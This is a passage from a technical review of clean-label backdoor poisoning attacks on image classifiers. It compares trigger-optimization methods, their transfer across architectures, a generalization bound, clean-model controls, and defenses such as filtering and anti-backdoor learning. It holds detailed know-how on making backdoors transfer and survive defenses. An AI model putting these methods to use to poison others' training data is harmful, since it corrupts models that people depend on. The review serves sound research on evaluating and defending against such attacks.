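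| Small network on MNIST | 78.72% | 97.03% |

The gain is large on MNIST and averages only about 5 points on CIFAR-10, where there was less room for improvement.

To measure the effect of optimizing the trigger, they switched to a visible patch of 8 by 8 pixels. They ran gradient matching on the same trained surrogates with two patches, one random and one optimized to fool the surrogate:

| Victim | Random patch | Optimized patch |
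|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 57.42% | 95.92% |
| VGG11 | 25.25% | 97.35% |
| MobileNetV2 | 15.00% | 41.68% |

The random-patch column shows results for Sleeper Agent without retraining. Its 57.42% is close to the 63.49% that Souri and colleagues measured for that version, which suggests a faithful reproduction. Optimizing the patch added 46 points on average, far more than gradient matching added on CIFAR-10, but the two gains are not directly comparable because one experiment used a patch and the other a faint pattern over the whole image. Testing the optimized patch without gradient matching would have allowed the comparison.

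Optimizing the patch did not always make up for the missing retraining. On MobileNetV2, the optimized patch without retraining reached 41.68%, compared with 75.96% for the full Sleeper Agent with a random patch. Lederer and colleagues found that the perturbation was hard to compute on MobileNetV2, and that the success of the whole attack closely followed the success of this first step.

These victims were also less accurate than the victim models used by Zeng and colleagues, correctly labeling 82% to 86% of clean CIFAR-10 images compared with about 95%. A model that has learned the natural features less well may depend more on a trigger, so the attack's success rates could be lower on better-trained victims.

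### Six pairs of architectures

Lederer and colleagues then tested every combination of three architectures, using the whole-image trigger. The table includes the same-architecture results for comparison:

| Surrogate | ResNet-18 victim | VGG11 victim | MobileNetV2 victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 90.65% (same) | 81.60% | 90.92% |
| VGG11 | 76.97% | 98.51% (same) | 95.56% |
| MobileNetV2 | 32.44% | 77.53% | 98.52% (same) |

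Attack success averages 76% across the six mismatched surrogate-victim pairs and 96% across the three matched ones. Sleeper Agent with a single ResNet-18 surrogate reached only about 30% on the other two networks, so Silent Killer transfers much better from the same surrogate. It even outperformed Sleeper Agent's four-network ensembles that excluded the victim's architecture.

The most striking result is that attacks made on ResNet-18 worked on MobileNetV2 90.92% of the time, while attacks made on MobileNetV2 worked on ResNet-18 only 32.44% of the time. This gap is unlikely to be due to chance, since the standard error of each average is about 6 points if results vary between class pairs as much as they did for Sleeper Agent.

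The remark that MobileNetV2 is a poor network for computing perturbations only partly explains the asymmetry. Lederer and colleagues made it about the patch. The whole-image pattern computed on MobileNetV2 worked on 98.52% of triggered images when the victim was another MobileNetV2, so the surrogate did produce a usable trigger. More likely, that trigger relied on features that ResNet-18 does not share. The victim matters too, since MobileNetV2 was easy to attack with every surrogate.

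Lederer and colleagues did not repeat the cross-architecture tests without gradient matching, so it is unclear which stage causes the transfer. The perturbation can also fool some models trained without any poisons, so not all of this success is due to a backdoor.

### Training a generator and a surrogate in turn

Silent Killer computes its trigger on a surrogate trained only on clean data, but the victim will train on data that includes poisons. *COMBAT* (Huynh, Nguyen and colleagues, AAAI 2024) describes this as a chicken-and-egg problem, because finding the best trigger requires the poisoned model, which can't be trained without the trigger. *COMBAT* therefore develops the trigger and the poisoned model together.

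The trigger comes from a generator, a second network that takes an image and outputs a faint pattern for that image. Let *G*(*x*) be the image with its pattern added and lightly smoothed. For each small batch of training images, the attacker first updates the surrogate *f* to reduce

$$\sum_{\text{clean}} \mathcal{L}(f(x),y)\;+\sum_{\text{poisoned}} \mathcal{L}(f(G(x)),t).$$

This imitates the victim's training. The poisoned images all belong to the target class, so every label is correct. The attacker then holds *f* fixed and updates the generator to reduce

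$$\sum_{x}\Big[\mathcal{L}(f(G(x)),t)+a\,\|\text{pattern}\|_2+b\,\mathcal{L}(h(G(x)),y)\Big].$$

This sum runs over images of every class. The first term is small when the surrogate assigns triggered images to the target class. If the surrogate has seen triggers only on birds, for example, this term measures whether what it learned carries over to trucks. The second term keeps the pattern faint. The third is small when *h*, a separate classifier trained on clean data, still recognizes each triggered image correctly. This discourages patterns that would fool a model even without poisoning. The constants *a* and *b* set the weights of the second and third terms. Including the third term did not weaken the attack, and success on three convolutional victims was 3 to 5 points higher with it.

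Alternation should reduce the dependence on any one model because the surrogate's weights keep changing. A pattern that relies on quirks of one set of weights loses its effect a few batches later. One that works throughout training is more likely to work on a victim with different weights. Sleeper Agent retrains its surrogate for a similar reason, but only a few times. However, all the surrogates in one COMBAT run share an architecture, so this reasoning does not directly extend to victims with a different architecture.

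In an earlier attack, Luo, Li and colleagues (*Enhancing Clean Label Backdoor Attack with Two-phase Specific Triggers*, 2022) trained a similar generator against a single fixed, pretrained ResNet-18. On target-class images, the generator's pattern had to push the prediction toward the class to which the network gave the lowest probability, so that the victim would have to rely on the trigger. On all other images, it had to push the prediction toward the target class. With 5% of a ten-class ImageNet subset poisoned, the attack succeeded 98.98% of the time at a bound of 30/255, but only 36.10% at 10/255. The victim fine-tuned the same pretrained network for one epoch, so the test involved very little transfer.

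Huynh and colleagues compared alternation with using a surrogate fixed after clean training. Alternation gave higher success rates on CIFAR-10, especially for faint triggers. They plotted this comparison for several trigger strengths but not several architectures, so it supports the method in general more than the idea that alternation improves transfer.

### COMBAT on other architectures

For the transfer tests, the surrogate was a ResNet-18 or a close variant. Huynh and colleagues used a bound of 10/255 and poisoned 5% of the training set:

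| Dataset | Same architecture | MobileNetV2 | VGG13 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 97.73% | 98.70% | 97.10% | 87.10% |
| ImageNet, 10 classes | 83.78% | 88.22% | 80.89% | 23.11% |
| CelebA (faces) | 99.84% | 99.48% | 97.57% | 99.77% |

Among the convolutional networks, changing the architecture had almost no effect on the success rate, and MobileNetV2 was slightly easier to attack than the surrogate's own architecture on two of the three datasets. However, the attack poisoned 5% of the CIFAR-10 training set, which is half of the target class, and with so many poisons the results are too close to 100% to show small differences. With only 25 poisons and a bound of 16/255, success fell to 72.31% even on the surrogate's own architecture. In the same test, Narcissus reached 47.86% without its usual amplification.

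The attack clearly failed only against the transformer on ImageNet, where it succeeded 23.11% of the time. Huynh and colleagues attribute this to the size of the dataset, since 13,000 images may be too few to train a transformer, and point to the high success rate on the much larger CelebA. But this transformer classified 81.20% of clean images correctly, about 8 to 10 points below the convolutional victims. On CIFAR-10 the transformer trailed them by about 17 points, and the attack still succeeded 87.10% of the time. Poor learning of the task is therefore not enough to explain the low success rate on ImageNet.

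A single generator can also produce triggers for several target classes. In another experiment, Huynh and colleagues gave the generator the desired class as a second input and poisoned images from all ten CIFAR-10 classes. The attacker could then choose any class as the target at test time, with a success rate of 99.07%.

### What a generalization bound requires of a trigger

The attacks described so far rest on intuition about what a victim will learn. *Generalization Bound and New Algorithm for Clean-Label Backdoor Attack* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) instead starts from a generalization bound, a theorem that limits a model's error on new data in terms of its error on the training data. Standard bounds assume that training and test data come from the same distribution, but poisoning the training set breaks that assumption.

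Their first result concerns clean images. With β as the poisoned share of the target class and *N* as the number of training images, it gives

$$\text{clean test error} \;\le\; \frac{4-2\beta}{1-\beta}\;\text{training error} + O\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt N}\right)$$

with high probability. The factor is about 4.2 when a tenth of the class is poisoned and 6 when half of it is, and it grows without limit as β approaches 1. This agrees with what Turner and colleagues saw when they poisoned a whole class and the model could no longer recognize it without the trigger.

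The second result, on triggered images, needs more assumptions, because the victim never trains on a triggered truck. Let *F* be the victim, *G* a network trained on clean data, and *P*(*x*) the trigger pattern for image *x*. The theorem has three conditions:

- **The trigger hides the target class from a clean model.** On triggered target-class images, *G* gives the correct class an average probability of at most *q*.
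- **Triggers look alike across classes.** Any set of patterns is at most λ times as likely to occur on images from other classes as on target-class images. If every image gets the same pattern, λ is 1.
- **The backdoor responds to the trigger regardless of the image.** The difference between *F* and *G* in the probability of the target class is nearly the same for *P*(*x*) alone as for *x* + *P*(*x*), within τ on average.

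Under these conditions, with probability close to 1 − δ, the share of triggered images that escape the target class is at most

$$\lambda\, O\!\left(\frac{\text{training loss}+R}{\beta}+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{N\beta}}+q+\tau+\frac{\lambda-1}{\lambda}\right),$$

where *R* measures how flexible the class of networks is and usually shrinks as the data grows.

The proof shows that a victim trained to classify triggered birds as "bird" also classifies triggered trucks as "bird". A clean model no longer classifies the triggered bird images as "bird", so the victim's answer must come from the trigger. By the third condition, the victim then gives the same answer for the trigger alone. By the second condition, it also does so for the triggers that appear on trucks. Applying the third condition again extends the result to trucks carrying those triggers.

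The expression omits large constants. With λ = 1, ten equally sized classes and a tenth of the target class poisoned, the final step of the proof multiplies the average training loss by 400 and *q* by 2. An average training loss of 0.0025 is then enough to raise the bound to 100%, which makes it uninformative. The theorem is therefore more useful for designing triggers than for predicting success rates.

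The conditions are also not necessary for an attack to work. Narcissus optimizes its trigger to make a clean model more confident in the target class, and COMBAT's third term trains the generator to keep a clean model's predictions correct. Both push *q* toward 1, the opposite of what the first condition requires, yet both attacks succeed.

### An attack built to meet the conditions

Yu and colleagues combined two kinds of perturbation. Over most of the image, they used an adversarial perturbation that hides the image's true class, to keep *q* low. In the upper left corner, they put a "shortcut", a pattern so simple that a linear boundary can separate images that have it from images that don't. Shortcuts tend to be similar from one image to the next, which helps with the second condition. They should also help with the third, though the formal argument assumes that the difference between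 the victim and the clean network behaves in a certain simple way. Yu and colleagues prove that linear functions and some simple functions built from them behave this way, but they do not prove it for deep networks.

The attacker uses two surrogates and half of the clean training data. For CIFAR-10, an adversarially trained VGG9 supplies the adversarial part and a two-layer network supplies the shortcut. Neither surrogate depends on the victim, so the attacker uses the same triggers against every victim. With a bound of 16/255, no amplification and 1% of the training set poisoned, the attack succeeded 93% of the time on ResNet-18, 91% on VGG16 and 90% on WRN34-10, a wider and deeper relative of ResNet-18. All three victims differ from the surrogates. VGG16 belongs to the same family as VGG9, but this gave the attack no visible advantage.

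The attack also worked on other datasets, again with different architectures for surrogate and victim. It reached 92% on CIFAR-100 and 82% on a 100-class version of Tiny-ImageNet. Both attacks poisoned 0.8% of the training set, or about 80% of the target class. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, it reached 79%. But the triggers are specific to the dataset, and those made for CIFAR-10 did not work on CIFAR-100.

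The theory doesn't explain the transfer between architectures. The adversarial part has to hide the target class from a clean network comparable to the victim, but the attacker computes it on a VGG9. Yu and colleagues rely here on the known tendency of adversarial examples to transfer between models.

They tested the conditions by comparing their trigger with simpler ones. The second column of the table below gives a clean model's loss on triggered images, which is high when the trigger hides the class. The third gives the loss of a small classifier trained to tell triggered images from clean ones, which is low when the trigger is a good shortcut.

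| Trigger at 16/255 | Clean model's loss | Separation loss | Success on ResNet-18 | Success on VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One random pattern | 2.40 | 0.014 | 12% | 16% |
| Universal adversarial perturbation | 2.92 | 0.002 | 51% | 63% |
| Separate adversarial perturbations | 8.92 | 1.27 | 22% | 44% |
| Shortcut only | 1.19 | 0.0001 | 30% | 33% |
| Combination | 6.53 | 0.001 | 93% | 91% |

The loss columns are for ResNet-18. The success rates appear to count target-class images, so a trigger with no effect would score about 10%, and the random pattern had almost no effect. Neither component worked well alone, and the combination worked far better than either, as the theory suggests. But this advantage depends on a tight bound. At 32/255, the random pattern and the combination both reached 99% on ResNet-18. Yang and colleagues group COMBAT and this attack among the methods that depend on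 learning. In 2026, they reported that a fixed pattern made without a surrogate outperformed every pixel-bounded clean-label attack they tested.

At 8/255, the combined attack reached only 33% on ResNet-18 and 48% on VGG16. The victims had still learned the trigger, since they assigned the pattern to the target class 92% and 95% of the time when Yu and colleagues gave them the pattern without an underlying image. On a real photograph, the natural features usually outweighed the trigger. This looks like a failure of the third condition, because the response to the trigger depended heavily on whether there was an image behind it.

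Yu and colleagues' reruns of older attacks are harder to interpret. To hold every attack to the same bound, they replaced visible patches with faint whole-image patterns that had similar features in a convolutional network. The Hidden Trigger attack then reached 75% on ResNet-18, compared with at most 4% in the two earlier tests on that network trained from scratch. The conversion itself optimizes the trigger, which may be why it helped so much. The generator attack of Luo and colleagues reached 70% on ResNet-18 and 68% on VGG16 in the same comparison, and 8% on Tiny-ImageNet.

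### Poisoned images from a generator

*Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* uses the same theorem to explain why attacks weaken on synthetic images. People with small datasets sometimes enlarge them with an image generator such as Stable Diffusion. In this study, the generator made four new versions of each image, and the attacker poisoned some of the new target-class images, up to 20% of the enlarged class. Averaged over six small datasets, COMBAT's success rate fell from 22.70% on the original data to 7.86% with generated data, and Narcissus's fell from 25.31% to 18.35%.

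The proposed explanation concerns *q*, the probability that a clean model still gives to the correct class on triggered target-class images. The study calls this quantity "adversarial perturbation sensitivity", a confusing name, since a high value means that the trigger disturbs the clean model less. According to the study, *q* is the only term in the bound that depends on whether the images are natural or generated. The measured values were:

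| Dataset | Existing attacks, natural images | Existing attacks, generated images | New attack, generated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 10 classes | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.38 |
| Pets | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.23 |

On ImageNet, *q* rose from 0.33 to 0.45 as COMBAT's success rate fell from 40.89% to 14.89%. But on Pets, a set of cat and dog photographs, COMBAT fell from 18.08% to 4.40% and Narcissus from 32.44% to 11.15%, while *q* rose by only 0.01, which is hardly enough to have caused the drops. The new attack also doesn't fit the pattern of higher *q* going with lower success. On ImageNet, it succeeded 72.44% of the time despite a higher *q* than the existing attacks had on natural images.

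The argument by elimination has a gap as well. The third condition averages over images, so τ may also change when the images do. A looser upper bound also allows more failures without implying that they will happen. With the constants from the proof, a *q* of 0.33 adds 0.66 to the bound and a *q* of 0.45 adds 0.90, so the bound is close to uninformative in both cases. Sensitivity may well contribute to the drop, but two datasets with conflicting results do not establish that it does.

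The new attack moves the trigger into the generator's latent space, the compressed representation from which Stable Diffusion produces an image. It applies one learned scaling and one learned shift to that representation, chosen so that a fixed surrogate assigns the resulting images to the target class. With ResNet-18 as the surrogate, the success rates were:

| Small dataset | ResNet-18 | MobileNetV2 | VGG13 | Vision transformer |
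|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 98.27% | 74.09% | 76.44% | 84.91% |
| ImageNet, 10 classes | 72.44% | 70.33% | 84.22% | 50.00% |
| CelebA | 97.56% | 76.33% | 91.11% | 98.19% |

On CIFAR-10, changing the architecture lowered the success rate by 13 to 24 points, a larger drop than COMBAT's on the full dataset. Even so, a single frozen surrogate achieved success rates of at least 50% on every victim, including the transformer on ImageNet, so this much transfer does not require alternation. The limit on this trigger applies to the latent representation and not to individual pixels, so the trigger may change an image more than COMBAT's limit of 10/255 would allow.

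## Separating a learned backdoor from an adversarial perturbation

An optimized trigger can change the predictions of an unpoisoned model. Silent Killer's trigger is a universal adversarial perturbation that fools a clean surrogate, and in the linear example for Narcissus, the pattern made a clean model classify a truck as a bird. When a trigger made on one architecture works on another, part of its success may therefore be ordinary transfer of an adversarial perturbation, which would have happened without poisoning.

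The difference matters to the victim because cleaning the training data can remove a learned backdoor but not the effect of an adversarial perturbation. An attacker who only wants the wrong prediction may not care which one causes it. The two also transfer for different reasons. A backdoor transfers if the victim model learns the trigger from the poisons, whereas an adversarial perturbation transfers if the surrogate and victim models already respond to images in similar ways.

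Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Poisoning-based Backdoor Attacks for Arbitrary Target Label with Positive Triggers*, classify triggers by their effect on a clean model. A positive trigger moves an image toward the target class, a negative one moves it away, and a neutral one, such as a small checkered square in a corner, does neither. They deliberately use positive triggers, computing a separate perturbation for each image and target class with a clean classifier and a bound of about 13/255. In one comparison, these perturbations succeeded 61.36% of the time on a clean model and 96.82% on a poisoned one. On average, poisoning added 34.35 points. The effect on clean models is too large to ignore, although it may well be smaller for Narcissus and Silent Killer, because a single pattern for all images is usually weaker than a perturbation tailored to each one.

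### The controls

The main control is the clean-model success rate, measured on models that match the victims in everything except the poisons. The architectures must match because a perturbation computed on a ResNet may fool clean ResNets more often than clean VGG networks. A transfer test with three surrogates and three victims therefore needs nine clean-model rates, one for each surrogate-victim pair.

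The clean model must also be tested with the trigger at the same strength used on the victim. Amplification makes a learned trigger easier for the victim to detect, but it also makes an adversarial perturbation more disruptive. When Lederer and colleagues ran Narcissus without amplification, it succeeded 59.06% of the time on ResNet-18 with 500 poisons, compared with 97.36% in the original experiment, which used amplification and only 25 poisons. The two experiments may differ in other ways, but amplification probably explains much of the gap. Determining which of the two effects it strengthened would require testing a clean model with the amplified trigger.

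A second control is a random pattern with the same bound as the trigger. Any strong pattern can make images harder to recognize, and the network may then favor one class. If a random pattern sends many images to the target class on a clean model, that part of the effect does not depend on optimization. If it does so only on the poisoned model, the victim may have learned to respond to disturbances in general rather than to this trigger.

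Poisoning the training set with a random pattern tests whether the victim would learn any pattern the attacker inserted. Yang and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10 with 20 poisons and a bound of 10/255. Random color noise succeeded 0.64% of the time, and a random pattern that made each pixel lighter or darker by the full 10/255 succeeded 4.15% of the time. At this budget, the size of a pattern is evidently not enough to make it work as a backdoor.

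### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, an attacker adds a trigger to 1,000 test images from outside the target class. A poisoned model assigns 900 of them to the target class, and a clean model with the same architecture assigns 550. The poisons therefore raise the trigger's success rate from 55% to 90%, an increase of 35 percentage points, for this architecture and trigger strength.

This difference does not mean that 550 of the 900 images are adversarial successes and the other 350 are backdoor successes. At least 900 + 550 − 1,000 = 450 images and at most 550 fool both models, so between 350 and 450 fool only the poisoned model. When an image fools both, the poisoned model may be responding to the trigger it learned, to the features that fooled the clean model, or to both.

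The difference can also understate the strength of the backdoor, which might have been enough by itself to misclassify all 900 images. The clean model already misclassified 55% of them, so the poisons could add at most 45 points. They added 35, or 78% of that maximum.

The control can also change a conclusion about transfer. Suppose the attacker uses the same surrogate against two victims, again with invented numbers:

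| Victim | Poisoned model | Clean model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same architecture as surrogate | 90% | 55% | 35 points |
| Different architecture | 75% | 15% | 60 points |

The attack has less effect on the new architecture in the first column, mostly because the adversarial effect is smaller, but the poisons contribute more on the second victim than on the first. If the clean-model rate on the second victim were 70%, the same 75% would mean that the poisons had contributed almost nothing.

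The comparison needs several clean models and several poisoned ones, because results vary between training runs and class pairs. The averages for Sleeper Agent have standard errors of about 6 points. If both rates in a comparison were that uncertain, their difference would have a standard error of about 8.5 points, which is small enough to make a gain of 35 points clear but too large for a gain of 10.

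### Attacks with a clean-model figure

Sleeper Agent's patch is an arbitrary pattern, and Souri and colleagues describe the attack's success on the control, a clean ResNet-18, as almost zero. Nearly all of its 85.27% success rate on poisoned ResNet-18 models is therefore due to the poisons.

In Silent Killer, Lederer and colleagues plot the optimized trigger's success rate on clean models as dotted lines, next to its success rate with 50 to 400 poisons on three networks. This is the right comparison, but they give the values only in the plot. Their tables of results with 500 poisons and their test of transfer between architectures omit the clean-model rate. That rate matters most for their claim that the attack succeeds with as few as 50 poisons, because the attack's success rate should approach the clean-model rate as the number of poisons approaches zero.

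Training a model on the trigger with the target label is unlikely to make it respond to the trigger less, so a low success rate on a poisoned model can give a rough upper limit on the missing clean-model rate. Silent Killer's trigger made on MobileNetV2 had a success rate of only 32% on poisoned ResNet-18 models, so it probably works on no more than about a third of images when the model is clean. The rates for the other five mismatched pairs are too high to give a useful limit.

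While designing COMBAT, Huynh and colleagues found that their generator tended to produce adversarial noise unless the loss included a term involving a clean classifier. The term uses only one such classifier, but they expect the resulting patterns not to fool similar ones either, because adversarial effects tend to transfer. The term did not weaken the attack, so COMBAT's success does not seem to depend on fooling clean models.

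Among recent evaluations, the 2026 comparison by Yang and colleagues includes the clean-model control in full for their own trigger, a fixed checkerboard pattern:

| Dataset | Clean model | Clean model, trigger amplified by half | Poisoned model | Poisoned model, trigger amplified by half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5.20% | 5.18% | 95.72% | 99.76% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.07% | 0.08% | 96.39% | 99.48% |
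| CelebA-8 | 0.01% | 0.01% | 100.00% | 100.00% |
| ImageNet, 100 classes | 0.01% | 0.01% | 83.76% | 98.14% |

The attack success rate on clean models never exceeds 5.20%, and amplification raises success only on the poisoned models, so the effect is almost entirely a learned backdoor. The clean-model rate for CelebA-8 is oddly low. The clean model misclassifies about a fifth of ordinary faces, which would put about 3% in each wrong class if the errors were evenly spread. Perhaps the pattern pushes faces away from the target class on a clean model, but the discrepancy is tiny compared with the 100% success rate on the poisoned model.

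Yang and colleagues did not report the same control for the other attacks in their comparison. The control would have been more informative for those attacks, because several of them optimize their triggers on a surrogate and so have more opportunity to fool a clean model.

### The "Clean" column for Narcissus

The main results table in Zeng and colleagues has a "Clean" column, with attack success rates of 0.44% on CIFAR-10, 0.00% on PubFig and 0.13% on Tiny-ImageNet. Zeng and colleagues do not state which trigger they used for this column, or at what strength, so these may not be clean-model rates for the Narcissus trigger. The table covers eight attacks with several different triggers, and one number cannot be the control for all of them. The 0.44% also appears in a separate comparison of smoother triggers.

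The figures are close to what a clean model would produce with no trigger at all. On CIFAR-10, the clean model was 95.59% accurate, so it misclassified 4.41% of images. If those errors were spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, each class would receive

$$\frac{100\%-95.59\%}{9} \approx 0.49\%.$$

The same estimate gives 0.08% for PubFig and 0.18% for Tiny-ImageNet. All three estimates are near the published values. But a trigger with no effect on the clean model would give similar numbers, so the column doesn't show whether Zeng and colleagues tested the amplified trigger.

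Indirect evidence suggests that the Narcissus trigger does not often fool clean models. When Nguyen and colleagues poisoned only easy images, the trigger succeeded at most 13% of the time, even on the poisoned models. Its success rate on clean models was probably no higher, unless they tested with a weaker trigger than the original. In the CIFAR-10 test by Yang and colleagues, Narcissus stayed below 1% on poisoned models even with the trigger amplified to 15/255. But that is far weaker than the 48/255 that Zeng and colleagues used, and both Nguyen's and Yang's teams computed their own triggers. The original success rates are still probably due mostly to the poisons, but nobody can calculate how much without testing the original triggers on clean models. Such a test is especially needed for the triggers made on GoogLeNet, which almost never failed on any of the three victims.

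### What filtering can remove

Some defenses try to find and delete the poisons. In the tests by Souri and colleagues, the defender trained a network on the poisoned data, used it to identify suspicious images, deleted those images, and trained a second network from scratch on the rest. If the defender deleted every poison, the second network would be a clean model trained on slightly less data. The attack success rate would fall to the clean-model rate, which is not necessarily zero.

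In the invented example, a filter that removed every poison would reduce attack success from 90% to 55%. Someone who saw only the 55% might conclude that the filter had missed most of the poisons. No filter can reduce success further, because the remaining effect comes from how a network trained on clean images responds to the trigger.

This could explain why Silent Killer withstood three defenses much better than Sleeper Agent did. Private training, or DPSGD, limits how much any one example can change the weights and adds random noise to the updates. Activation clustering looks for unusual groups of images in the network's internal activations and removes them. Mixup trains the network on blends of pairs of images. Souri and colleagues and Lederer and colleagues tested all three on CIFAR-10 with the following results:

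| Defense | Sleeper Agent: success | Sleeper Agent: accuracy | Silent Killer: success | Silent Killer: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.27% | 92.31% | 91–99%, depending on network | 82.64% |
| Private training | 13.14% | 70.00% | 91.16% | 84.36% |
| Activation clustering | 15.17% | 72.38% | 71.28% | 73.13% |
| Mixup | 69.75% | 91.32% | 94.24% | 81.39% |

We would expect this contrast if much of Silent Killer's effect did not depend on the poisons, but the accuracy figures indicate that the two teams' defenses also differed in strength. Private training lowered accuracy by 22 points for Souri and colleagues, whereas the models of Lederer and colleagues became nearly 2 points more accurate. The noise and limits in private training normally reduce accuracy, so Lederer and colleagues probably used a much milder version. Activation clustering lowered accuracy by 20 points in one test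 and reduced it by less than 10 in the other, so the two filters probably removed different amounts of data. Neither team reports how many of the deleted images were poisons.

Mixup allows a fairer comparison because it lowered accuracy by about 1 point in both tests. Sleeper Agent's success fell by about 15 points under mixup, but the standard error of that drop is about 12 points, so the difference between the attacks may be smaller than it looks.

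The attacks also differ in ways unrelated to adversarial perturbations. Silent Killer's poisons start with the trigger in the image, while Sleeper Agent's do not contain it. This may affect how easily a filter finds them or how well the backdoor survives other training methods. A firm conclusion would require testing both attacks under the same defense settings and training clean models with each defense. The clean models would also show how often images are misclassified without a backdoor. When a defense lowers accuracy to 70%, evenly spread errors would put about 3% of images in each wrong class, so part of Sleeper Agent's remaining 13.14% may not be due to the trigger.

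### Other defenses against Sleeper Agent

Souri and colleagues conclude that defenses that weaken the attack cost too much accuracy to be attractive. Most of their results support this, but one is a partial exception:

| Defense | Attack success rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.27% | 92.31% |
| Spectral signatures | 37.17% | 89.94% |
| Adversarial training at 4/255 | 52.83% | 88.63% |
| Adversarial neuron pruning, mildest setting | 51.03% | 80.05% |
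| Adversarial neuron pruning, strongest setting | 3.35% | 16.56% |
| Anti-backdoor learning, 5 unlearning epochs | 70.72% | 87.53% |
| Anti-backdoor learning, 20 unlearning epochs | 59.51% | 64.55% |

Spectral signatures, which removes training images whose internal features are statistical outliers, cut the attack's success rate by more than half and lowered accuracy by only 2.4 points. Neuron pruning, which removes neurons that react strongly to small changes in the weights, stopped the attack only at a setting that left the model nearly useless.

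Adversarial training teaches a model to resist small perturbations, but it can evidently weaken a learned backdoor too. Sleeper Agent's patch had almost no effect on a clean model, yet adversarial training still reduced the attack's success by 32 points. A drop in success under adversarial training is therefore not enough to show that a trigger worked as an adversarial perturbation, and the trigger still has to be tested on a clean model.

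### Narcissus under fine-pruning and anti-backdoor learning

Fine-pruning removes neurons that are inactive on clean images and then trains the model a little more on clean data. Zeng and colleagues used 1,000 clean images to fine-prune a CIFAR-10 model on which the Narcissus attack succeeded 97.10% of the time. Across four settings, the attack still succeeded 90.8% to 96.5% of the time, while accuracy fell from 95.34% to between 94.1% and 95.0%. Higher learning rates reduced the model to random guessing.

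Zeng and colleagues suggest that the trigger activates many of the same neurons as real images of the target class, so pruning cannot remove its effect without damaging normal classification. This explanation is plausible for a backdoor, but it would apply equally to an adversarial perturbation that imitates the target class. Fine-pruning a clean model and testing the trigger on it would help distinguish the two.

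Anti-backdoor learning assumes that a network learns poisons faster than clean images. It sets aside the 1% of training images with the lowest loss early in training, and later trains the model to unlearn them. Zeng and colleagues tested it on a WideResNet-16-1, using a trigger computed on a ResNet-18:

| Poison rate | Accuracy before unlearning | Success before unlearning | Accuracy after unlearning | Success after unlearning |
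|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 89.37% | Not given | 85.46% | Not given |
| 0.05% | 89.54% | 100% | 83.27% | 98.47% |
| 0.5% | 89.41% | 100% | 75.31% | 100% |

The defense failed because it found almost no poisons. At the 0.05% poison rate, it set aside 500 images, including three birds and no poisons. At 0.5%, it set aside ten birds, three of them poisoned. The unlearning stage therefore removed mostly useful information, and the attack's survival is not evidence that the trigger is hard to unlearn.

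Zeng and colleagues trained the unpoisoned model in the first row with a different architecture from the surrogate, but they marked its attack success rate "NA". They could have run the amplified trigger on that model to measure how much of the 100% success rate came from ordinary adversarial transfer.

Another of their tests nearly provided the control. A detector for unusual high-frequency detail (rapid changes between neighboring pixels) flagged every sample with the original Narcissus trigger. Zeng and colleagues report the detection rate but not the result of deleting the flagged images and retraining. If the detector also caught all the poisoned training images, the retrained network would be a clean model.

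Yang and colleagues found that anti-backdoor learning also failed against their checkerboard. On CIFAR-10, the attack still succeeded 97.63% of the time after the defense, while accuracy fell to 91.37%. The poisons again did not have unusually low losses. Here the surviving effect is almost certainly a backdoor, because the checkerboard succeeded only 5.20% of the time on a clean model.

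## Comparison with fixed triggers and wrong labels

BadNets and Blend, two attacks from 2017, put a fixed trigger on images from other classes and relabel them as the target class. Neither needs a surrogate, so a mismatch between surrogate and victim can't weaken them. But anyone who checks the labels can spot a truck labeled "bird". Comparing these attacks with the surrogate-based ones gives an idea of how far an optimized trigger can make up for keeping the labels correct. It also shows how much success varies between architectures when the trigger isn't optimized on a surrogate.

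### A patch and a faint overlay

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, added one or a few bright pixels to a corner of MNIST digits and changed the labels. They tested the single-pixel trigger on all 90 pairs of source and target digits. In every case, the trained network classified at least 99.9% of triggered images as the target digit, while its error on ordinary digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points. They also attacked a traffic-sign detector, using a yellow square, a bomb or a flower about the size of a sticky note as the trigger. The detector classified 90% to 94% of triggered stop signs as speed-limit signs.

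The name "BadNets" now usually refers to this patch-and-relabel method alone, but in the original work the attacker also trained the model and sometimes changed the step size or batch size to make training converge. The poison rates were also high, since Gu and colleagues describe 10% of the training set as a small share.

Some first-layer filters in the MNIST networks responded specifically to the trigger. The networks learned to detect the pattern on their own, so the attacker doesn't need to know anything about their features in advance.

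Blend spreads the trigger over the whole image. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, mixed a photograph *x* with a pattern *k*, such as a cartoon cat or random noise:

$$x' = \alpha k + (1-\alpha)x.$$

With α = 0.2, a pixel value of 200 under a pattern value of 50 becomes 170, and no value can change by more than 51. Chen and colleagues assumed an attacker who knows neither the victim's architecture nor its training data. They tested the attack on face recognition, with about 600,000 images of 1,283 people, and used a fainter pattern in training than at test time, an early case of amplification. With 115 poisons and a random pattern at α = 0.2 in training, raising α at test time from 0.2 to 0.5 increased the attack's success rate from 53.74% to 97.43%. These figures count only predictions with a probability above 0.85.

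### One training step with a right and a wrong label

A logistic model with two classes shows why wrong labels help. Let *p* be the probability that the model gives to "bird" for an image *x* with an added trigger *d*:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot(x+d)+b)}}.$$

The poison has the label "bird" whether *x* shows a bird or a truck, so the prediction error is 1 − *p*. One gradient step of size η changes the weights to

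$$w_{\text{new}} = w + \eta\,(1-p)\,(x+d).$$

The trigger adds *w* · *d* to the score of any image, and this response grows by

$$(w_{\text{new}}-w)\cdot d = \eta\,(1-p)\,\big(x\cdot d + \|d\|^2\big).$$

Suppose the model gives "bird" a probability of 0.05 for a triggered truck and 0.95 for a triggered bird, so the errors are 0.95 and 0.05. If *x* · *d* is the same for both images, the truck increases the trigger's response 19 times as much as the bird does. For a pattern that changes every value in a CIFAR-10 image by 16/255, ‖*d*‖² is about 12.1 when pixels run from 0 to 1. With a step size of 0.01 and *x* · *d* equal to zero, the response grows by 0.115 for the truck and 0.006 for the bird.

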